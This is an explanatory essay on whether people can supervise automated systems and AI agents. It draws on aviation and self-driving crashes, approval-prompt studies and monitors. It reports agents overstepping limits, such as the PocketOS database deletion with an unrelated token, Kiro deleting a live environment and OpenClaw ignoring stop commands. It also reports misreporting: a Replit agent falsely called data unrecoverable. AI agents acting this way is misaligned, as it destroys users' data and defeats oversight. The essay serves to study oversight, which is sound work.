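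The autothrottle, which sets engine power, tried to reduce power during the climb. Friction held the right engine's lever in place, so the autothrottle pulled the left lever further back to compensate. With the right engine pushing harder, the plane tended to turn left. The crew had asked to turn right to avoid a cloud, and the autopilot was flying that turn.

| Altitude | Left engine speed | Right engine speed | What was happening |
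|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 ft | 91.8% | 91.8% | The crew arranged the right turn |
| 8,800 ft | 86.4% | 91.8% | The crew acknowledged an instruction to stop climbing at 11,000 ft |
| About 10,000 ft | 72.7% | 91.8% | A routine altitude alert sounded |
| 10,450 ft | 59.3% | 91.8% | The wings were level and the right turn had stopped |
| Shortly afterwards | 49% | 91.8% | The plane turned left as the first officer called for a change of altimeter setting |
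| About 10,700 ft | 35.1% | 91.8% | A warning sounded with the plane banked 37° to the left |

According to Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021*, the autopilot disengaged 83 seconds after the left lever first moved. The plane hit the sea about 25 seconds later. KNKT concluded that the pilots should have had enough time to notice the problem. The levers were visibly out of line, the engine instruments disagreed, and the attitude display showed that the plane was no longer banking right.

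The pilots were also dealing with the weather, the radio and two changes of altitude in those 83 seconds. Parasuraman and Manzey associate this kind of competing work with complacency. At first the plane turned right, as the crew expected. The flight data included a control input to the right while the left engine was losing power, so the autopilot was probably correcting for the imbalance. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until it is too late to correct.

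The bank-angle warning seems to have been the first sign of trouble the pilots recognized. The captain turned the control wheel left, which made the roll worse, and reversed it a couple of seconds later. KNKT thought he may have believed the plane was rolling too far to the right, the direction he had set for the turn. He had nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience and was able to intervene, but he apparently misunderstood what the plane was doing.

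The autothrottle's computer included a monitor that should have disconnected the autothrottle when the thrust became uneven. FlightGlobal reported that investigators believed a wrong signal from the spoilers, wing panels that help control roll, stopped the monitor from doing so. Without that automatic cut-off, the pilots had to notice the uneven thrust and deal with it.

The investigation into the Sriwijaya Air crash supports a more complicated account than the popular one, in which people trusted a reliable machine. Htin writes that the pilots were "lulled by the system's reliability" and failed to watch the engine instruments for several minutes. But they had less than a minute and a half before the autopilot disengaged, and the autothrottle was not reliable. The Jakarta Post's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) reports 65 problems with it in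 the maintenance logs since 2013. The captain had also commanded a flight in March 2020 on which uneven thrust rolled the same plane up to 41° to the left.

KNKT listed automation complacency and confirmation bias together as one of six contributing factors, and said only that they "might have" reduced monitoring. The pilots may have distrusted the autothrottle but still trusted the autopilot to complete a simple turn, or they may have learned from earlier faults to treat the problem as a nuisance. Either explanation would mean that people can become complacent about a machine they know is faulty, as long as things usually turn out fine.

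Better use of the plane's records might have exposed the fault before that day, but records help with oversight only if someone has the time and the duty to read them. The plane's recorder had captured seven episodes of uneven thrust that no pilot had entered in the technical log. The airline analyzed data from only a small share of its flights, and for three months it downloaded none, citing a lack of staff and equipment.

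### Policies that rely on human oversight

Governments have made human supervision a standard safeguard for the algorithms that officials use, such as tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some prohibited decisions made solely by an algorithm. Others stressed that officials must remain free to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. A third group required "meaningful" human involvement, for example that officials understand the system.

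Green concluded that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms promise protection that people can't provide. Requiring a person to take part achieves little if that person routinely accepts the algorithm's output. Letting officials override the algorithm helps only if they can tell which outputs are wrong, and they often override good recommendations while accepting bad ones. Explanations and training have not reliably fixed this. Green also argued that these policies give people a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm.

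The same criticism applies to responsibility disclaimers only when developers defend them as fair because the user was in control. An oversight policy fails if the official can't catch errors, because catching errors is its purpose, but a disclaimer can still determine who is liable. Defending that liability as fair because the user was in control assumes that the user could catch the agent's errors, and Green found little evidence that people can provide such oversight.

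There is evidence that people sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), cited by Gaube and colleagues, studied staff at a child-maltreatment hotline that used risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow scores that a technical glitch had made wrong, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. They also had other information about each case to compare with the score.

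Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. These experiments mostly concerned decisions and short creative tasks, so they are indirect evidence about an agent that takes fifty steps in a row. They do suggest that Ana's attention is worth much more on her client's expectations, which she knows well, than on the price comparison.

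### When supervision works

Even when people struggle to monitor an automated system, it can be far safer than the one it replaced, as commercial aviation suggests. Fortune (2018) reported that airline disasters had become increasingly rare as planemakers added automation, although automation-related crashes made up a growing share of those that still occurred. That share could have risen simply because automation had eliminated other kinds of crash.

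That safety record doesn't prove that a lone supervisor is enough. An airliner's two trained pilots have support from warning systems, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and investigators study failures so that manufacturers can change the design. After the Sriwijaya crash, Boeing called for repeated inspections of the sensors that had supplied the monitor's data.

Bainbridge described what operators need to have a chance of supervising automation well. They need alarms for rare events, and sometimes alarms that detect broken alarms. Automation should fail obviously, and if people must check its decisions, it should make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. Operators also need regular practice, either at the controls or in a simulator. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice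 in normal work.

Whether any of this is enough depends on how quickly the process can fail. If it can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, a manual shutdown may be adequate. If it can fail within seconds, Bainbridge thought it needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

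Unlike a flight crew, which must keep the plane flying while it works out what went wrong, an individual user can usually stop an agent halfway through a booking without hurting anyone. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown for processes that can be shut down with little loss, and a developer could follow that advice by making the agent stop whenever its plan conflicts with an instruction. Ana can't add that feature herself if the product lacks it. Stopping is also riskier in some tasks. An agent that stops between the two halves of a money transfer, for example, may leave a problem that someone has to fix.

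She gets independent warnings about only some of the agent's actions. Her bank may text her about a card payment, but she will get no similar alert if the agent concedes too much to a client in an email. The time she has to correct a mistake also varies. She may have a day to cancel a refundable ticket, but she can't stop a message that the agent has already sent.

Ana has relevant skill from years of booking travel, and she can preserve it by sometimes booking a trip herself. But she has no simulator for practising how to spot an agent's mistakes, which may change with an update, and she has no relief crew. Tom's larger competitor could assign an employee to review its agent's orders, with time set aside and authority to cancel them, while Ana supervises her agent between design jobs. She could review its sent messages every Friday afternoon and might discover that it keeps moving meetings,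 but only after the photographer has waited through Thursday morning.

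## How much of an AI agent's activity can an operator see, understand and stop?

Ana's Friday review can work only if her agent records what it did, she can follow that record, and she can stop what she finds. Evidence about current agents, much of it from 2026, bears on these conditions more directly than cockpit research does. Most of this evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software. Programmers are probably better than Ana at working out what a computer has done, so she is likely to find supervision harder than they do.

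### What operators can know and see

Operators usually have to learn how an agent tends to fail by using it. Staufer and colleagues examined what the developers of 30 agents had made public by the end of 2025. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself, as opposed to the model it runs on.

Operators can often see little of what an agent does during a run. Ten of the agents provided detailed records of their actions and the model's reasoning, and six more showed only summarized reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. These counts come mainly from public documents, so some products may show more than their developers advertise.

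A complete record can still be too long to use. Passi and Singh describe a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, so looking up the birthplaces would be a better way to check the answer.

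Checking only the answer can fail as well, as Passi and Singh saw in their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there gave an agent data from videos of fruit flies and asked it to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. The result passed because that fly's speeds were close enough to the group's average to fall within the permitted margin. A less typical fly would have produced a wrong number. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

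The same laboratory had a much easier check for another task, in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the lead researcher could plot both legs on one graph and see at a glance whether the lines alternated. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. But the graph would still look fine if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen when it moves data between programming languages that count from zero and languages that count from one.

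Devising a quick check therefore takes expertise, and the check catches only some errors. If Ana looked at her calendar after each booking, she would notice the moved meeting but not an email promising the client a discount.

She could also ask the agent what it did and why. Passi and Singh warn that these explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how a coding agent from Replit deleted 1,206 records from an entrepreneur's database. When he asked whether he could get them back, the agent told him he couldn't. The records were still recoverable, and an operator who believed the agent might have given up on them.

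### How many actions one person can check

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and its operator spends 20 seconds reviewing each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take about 3.3 hours. In one hour, an operator who does nothing else can check 180 of the 600 actions, or 30%.

Twenty seconds per check is a low estimate, because the average message in the Magentic-One log was about 80 words long and would take that long just to read. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If an agent worked at this hypothetical pace for all 20 hours, its user would need 67 hours a week to check everything.

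Few operators would try to review every action of an agent that takes 600 an hour. If only 5% of the actions could do lasting harm, a reviewer would have 30 to check each hour and could spend two minutes on each. But it is difficult to pick out the right 30. A command that deletes a scratch file may look almost the same as one that deletes a customer database, and the reviewer may not be able to tell them apart without knowing what the file contains.

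### What people do with approval prompts

Developers commonly use approval prompts to flag actions that need a person's attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts if 99% of the commands were harmless.

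By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. Some of these rejections will be matters of taste, but they show that people are willing to refuse. A plan describes the proposed work in ordinary language, whereas a permission prompt may show only a single line of code, with no indication of its consequences.

Anthropic also ran a test in which it knew which command people should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. The test changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 20 seconds per prompt,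 a user would reach 50 prompts in about 17 minutes.

The testers may have been less careful because they had no code of their own to lose, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing prompts with an automated check. But the result would be worrying even if it were far too pessimistic, because users who rejected four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would still approve nearly half of them.

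*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. These users checked the agent's code more carefully than its actions, although a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code.

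People who knew about the risks didn't seem to supervise agents more closely. Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. The sample was not representative and people may misremember their habits, but the survey gives little support to the idea that another warning would make operators supervise better.

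Respondents who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, less often approved actions without careful review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the company's policy states. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and planting wrong but harmless proposals to see whether reviewers notice. Without evidence like that, a log showing that an operator clicked "allow" 40 times reveals very little about whether the operator could have caught an error.

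### From approving each step to stepping in

A more favorable explanation for why people stop reading prompts is that they supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that experienced users of Claude Code tend to stop reviewing each action and let the agent run, "intervening only when needed". Blockchain News reported that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. It also reported that interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

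If the favorable account is right, experienced users supervise better by stepping in when an agent goes wrong than by approving each action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). A prompt to approve a single command may not reveal these errors of judgment.

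But interruptions might have risen even if people caught no more errors than before, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. The Decoder also considered the increase small compared with the growth in autonomy. The longest stretches that Claude Code worked before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, which leaves more work for each interruption to cover.

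Interruption counts include only the problems people noticed. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, found that users either interrupted or objected after 50.2% of their prompts. Most of these objections came after the agent had finished its turn. Users who left all of the writing to the agent objected about as often as the others, yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in their code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. The two groups may have had different skills and projects, so the style of work may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that people can correct an agent frequently and miss important problems.

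Correcting an agent afterwards is a reasonable way to supervise it when it writes code that nobody has used yet, because the programmer can ask for another version. Correction is much less useful once the agent has sent a message or spent money.

An operator also needs a working control to step in. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four had none, even though they could run on their own. Some business products only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Users could not easily redirect two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and one from Browser Use, until the agents had finished.

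A typed instruction to stop may not be enough either. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her permission. The agent's memory system lost that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several commands from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she shut down the program. She saw the problem, understood it and reacted at once, which most operators could not hope to do, but she still lost the emails the agent had already deleted.

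### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of PocketOS's live database to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published an angry account the next day, and Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, published its own a few days later. Crane and Railway each had a reputation to protect, but their accounts agree on most of what happened.

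In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the company was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.

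To do that, it needed a token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses, but the token also gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which contained PocketOS's live data, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds, less than half the time allowed above for reviewing one action.

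Crane wrote that he had no idea the token could delete anything and that Railway offered no way to limit one. But in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. These limits also concern where a token works more than what it can do, so a token restricted to the live environment, where PocketOS presumably needed it, might still have been able to delete the volume.

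PocketOS had given the agent safety rules. When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, it listed the principles it had violated, which he treats as a confession. This list calls for the same caution as any other explanation an agent generates after the event. The main rule it quoted prohibits destructive git commands, which alter the stored history of a program's code. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the agent may have violated the rule's intent but not its wording. Either way, the rule was only an instruction to the model, with no technical means of blocking the request.

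Recovery was slow mainly because PocketOS couldn't start it. Anyone deleting the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older route the agent used didn't allow this. The deletion also made the volume's backups appear to be gone, and the latest one Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

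Railway had separate backups stored elsewhere that could have undone the damage at any point that weekend, but only Railway could use them. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Railway's chief executive said his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

| What happened | What PocketOS could have done | What Cursor could have done | What Railway could have done |
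|---|---|---|---|
| The agent found a powerful token | Used a narrower token, and stored it where the agent couldn't read it | Stopped the agent from using credentials unrelated to its task | Explained the token's powers when Crane created it |
| The agent decided to delete a volume | Required approval for such commands, if its settings allowed | Blocked destructive requests in software until a person approved them | Nothing, because the request had not reached it |
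| The request reached Railway | Nothing in nine seconds | Nothing, once the agent had sent it | Asked for confirmation, or delayed the deletion |
| The data disappeared | Kept a recent copy with another company | Nothing | Restored its own backup sooner |

PocketOS's best chances to avoid losing its data all came before the agent started, because Crane could do nothing once the request was on its way. Two of them depended on knowing what the token could do, which Railway's design had made hard to see. Keeping a separate backup didn't depend on that knowledge. Software companies ordinarily keep a copy of important data somewhere else, and by Crane's own account Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. He doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands.

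Railway was in the best position to limit the damage, because a delay before deletion protects a customer against a careless employee or a faulty script as well as an agent. Railway added the 48-hour delay to the older route within days. Cursor couldn't know what PocketOS had meant the token for, but it could have paused at a command to delete storage. Anthropic, the model's developer, could also have made the outcome less likely by training Claude to ask when it lacks a credential. No single party controlled every step, and neither PocketOS nor Cursor could reverse the deletion.

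### When approved steps add up to an unapproved outcome

Huang argues that oversight often happens at the wrong level. A user approves a task, such as fixing a fault, and the agent then asks permission for individual operations, such as running a command. The harm appears in the outcome, which perhaps nobody has considered. Huang imagines a record that shows 47 approvals from a user but not what they would produce together.

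Suppose Ana asks an agent to send a new client some examples of her work. The agent asks permission to open her projects folder, copy it to an online drive, make the drive viewable by anyone with the link, and email the link to the client. Each step makes sense, and she allows them all. But the folder also holds invoices and unreleased designs for her other clients, which the new client can now read, and the agent never asked Ana whether she wanted to share those.

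One of Huang's real examples is a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarizes a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system. The agent determined it should "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

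The engineers had approved the task and given Kiro the access to perform it, but according to Huang, nobody had approved deleting a live environment as the solution. The outage therefore illustrates a gap between the task and the outcome, though it is a poor example of a person clicking through a long series of prompts. The Decoder quotes an Amazon employee as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes. On this occasion it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

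Amazon disputes much of this account. It blames "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. It also says the interruption affected one tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon is probably right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage. But permissions that are safe for an engineer who would never delete the environment may be unsafe for an agent that might.

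Amazon had an advantage over Crane because it had built the agent, Kiro, and operated both Kiro and the cloud service on which it acted. After the outage, Amazon could require a second person to review access to live systems, and it could also have changed Kiro. Crane had to ask two other companies to change their products. However, developers have also failed to contain their own agents.

### What monitors, logs and undo can add

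An automated monitor can check every action without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. In August 2026, Anthropic started making one the default for Claude Code customers on several plans. In this "auto mode", a separate classifier examines each action and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user.

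The monitor did far better than people on the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown its 1,053 testers. It blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the monitor missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%) and let 110 through. With a monitor like this one in place, having a person click through prompts as well would have made almost no difference.

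Anthropic also found an advantage for auto mode in real use, though a smaller one than in the test. In sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

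Monitors also miss harmful behavior, especially when someone is trying to fool them. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with artificial examples of harmful behavior. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of them, down from 12%. Anthropic says these attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted. It also reports that within the company, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 computing units and from publishing an internal report on a public website. These cases are good evidence that monitors are useful and that a capable agent at a leading developer sometimes attempts such actions.

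Anthropic found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, yet it still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The recommendation is compatible with the finding, because someone who reviews one important change a day, with time to look into it, is better placed to catch a problem than a tester on their fiftieth prompt. The monitor's fallback is harder to defend, because it hands decisions back to the user during unusually troublesome sessions. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

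A general monitor won't have information about most of what Ana cares about. It can detect that a command would delete a database, but rescheduling a meeting looks normal for a booking agent. Anthropic lets organizations add their own rules about what Claude Code must never do, which helps only with problems they have thought of. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges a similar drawback with sandboxes, which isolate an agent from anything it could damage. They are safe, but somebody has to reconfigure them for each new capability.

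Monitors therefore shift some of the power to prevent harm from the operator to the monitor's developer. Ana can choose whether to use a monitor and may be able to adjust it, but its developer decides what it checks for and sees how often it fails. If a monitor catches 89% of dangerous actions and its user catches 14%, improving the monitor is likely to prevent more harm than asking the user to watch more carefully.

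Logs are mainly useful after an agent has acted. The biologists used them to find the single fly, and Ana could use them to explain to her client why the meeting moved. But only 20% of the programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions, even though programmers are better equipped to do so than most people.

Undo functions require the least of the operator. Someone who can reverse an action doesn't need to have predicted it or watched it happen, as long as they notice within the period allowed. If the 48-hour delay had applied to the older route into Railway in April, Crane could have discovered the deletion on Friday afternoon and cancelled it himself. But undo works best on things that stay inside one system, such as files and databases. Ana can move the meeting back in her own calendar, but once her client has read the email and rearranged the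 day, she can only apologize and ask them to change it again.

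## What is a moral crumple zone, and do real cases fit the idea?

When Ana apologizes for the moved meeting, her client will probably assume that she made the mistake, because the email came from her account and the client has never heard of the company that made the booking agent. Ana may be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the person's expense. Passi and Singh apply the term to people who use AI agents, and fear that these users may become "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

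### How it differs from scapegoating

People can scapegoat anyone, with or without a machine. Elish thinks blame falls on the nearest operator of an automated system because of how institutions have set the system up, and that this can happen without anyone intending it. Her clearest example is aviation, where US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot gets that time, takes over and crashes, only the pilot can have failed by the official definitions.

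An approval prompt can have the same effect. Suppose the maker of Ana's agent considers it to work correctly if it asks before every payment. It asked and she clicked "allow", so by that standard the mistake is hers, even though the prompt left out the arrival time.

Elish writes about how the press and the public assign blame and leaves legal liability aside. But she expects public perceptions to influence accident reports and the law. She also warns that people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights.

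### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted.

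Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The president's commission on the accident wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this story left out the designers of a control room that misled them, and the managers who had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running. The operators had plenty of control over the pumps but couldn't see what they most needed to know.

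Air France Flight 447 is a harder case for Elish's idea because its pilots had more of what they needed to prevent the crash. Over the Atlantic in 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, and the plane was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute later. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

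Elish concedes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but argues that the cockpit made both hard to use. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose too far, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. CNN's report mentioned this in its second half, after describing the pilots' failure to understand the situation.

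Both accidents fit Elish's idea if "limited control" includes control that poor design made hard to use, but less well if it means the operators had no realistic chance of preventing them. Her evidence that blame went to the wrong people is fairly weak because it is largely selected news stories. The official investigations criticized design or training as well as the crews.

Elish includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A software error made the machine report that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered more. The New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake". The technicians could not know about the error unless patients reported pain, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. People seem more likely to blame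 operators who had some power to prevent an accident but not enough, especially when the accident makes news before anyone has examined the design. Most people who run AI agents have this partial power.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish predicted that self-driving cars would probably create moral crumple zones, and she discussed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, before investigators had finished examining it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. She worked for Uber, which was both developer and operator because it had built the system and put it on the road.

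The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Video showed her looking down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before. Her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard.

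The board also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of safety drivers and its failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and to rely on Vasquez instead.

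Volvo's automatic braking would probably have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations, Volvo's braking avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The car actually hit her at 39 mph. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's braking available.

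Uber had also made Vasquez's job harder. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one. A camera recorded each driver, but managers rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber therefore knew about the problem, though the 18 cases don't measure how common it was. The board found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

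Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Maricopa County's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighboring Yavapai County. In a short letter, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons but recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

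She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor saying she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee. The defense also said she had been looking at a work messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. She had instead told the NTSB that she was using the car's touchscreen, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

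Htin calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" and attributes her distraction to the vigilance decrement, the fading of attention during passive monitoring. The streaming records don't fit that explanation well, because they cover the whole trip, not just its later part. Complacency built up over earlier trips is a more plausible explanation, since she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and the board described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

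Tempe is therefore only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing what Uber had trained her to do. But Uber, which had more time to think and more information about the risks, could also have prevented it in several ways, and only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami divided responsibility differently after a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33%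 responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation against it, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot could operate, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. In effect, they said Tesla had controls that could have worked even when the driver wasn't paying attention.

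Tesla's supporters think the jury punished the company for a reckless driver's behavior. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argues that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for things that aren't there. These are good arguments against requiring that kind of braking, but they are weaker against restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, because McGee might have kept his eyes on the road if he had known he was doing all the driving.

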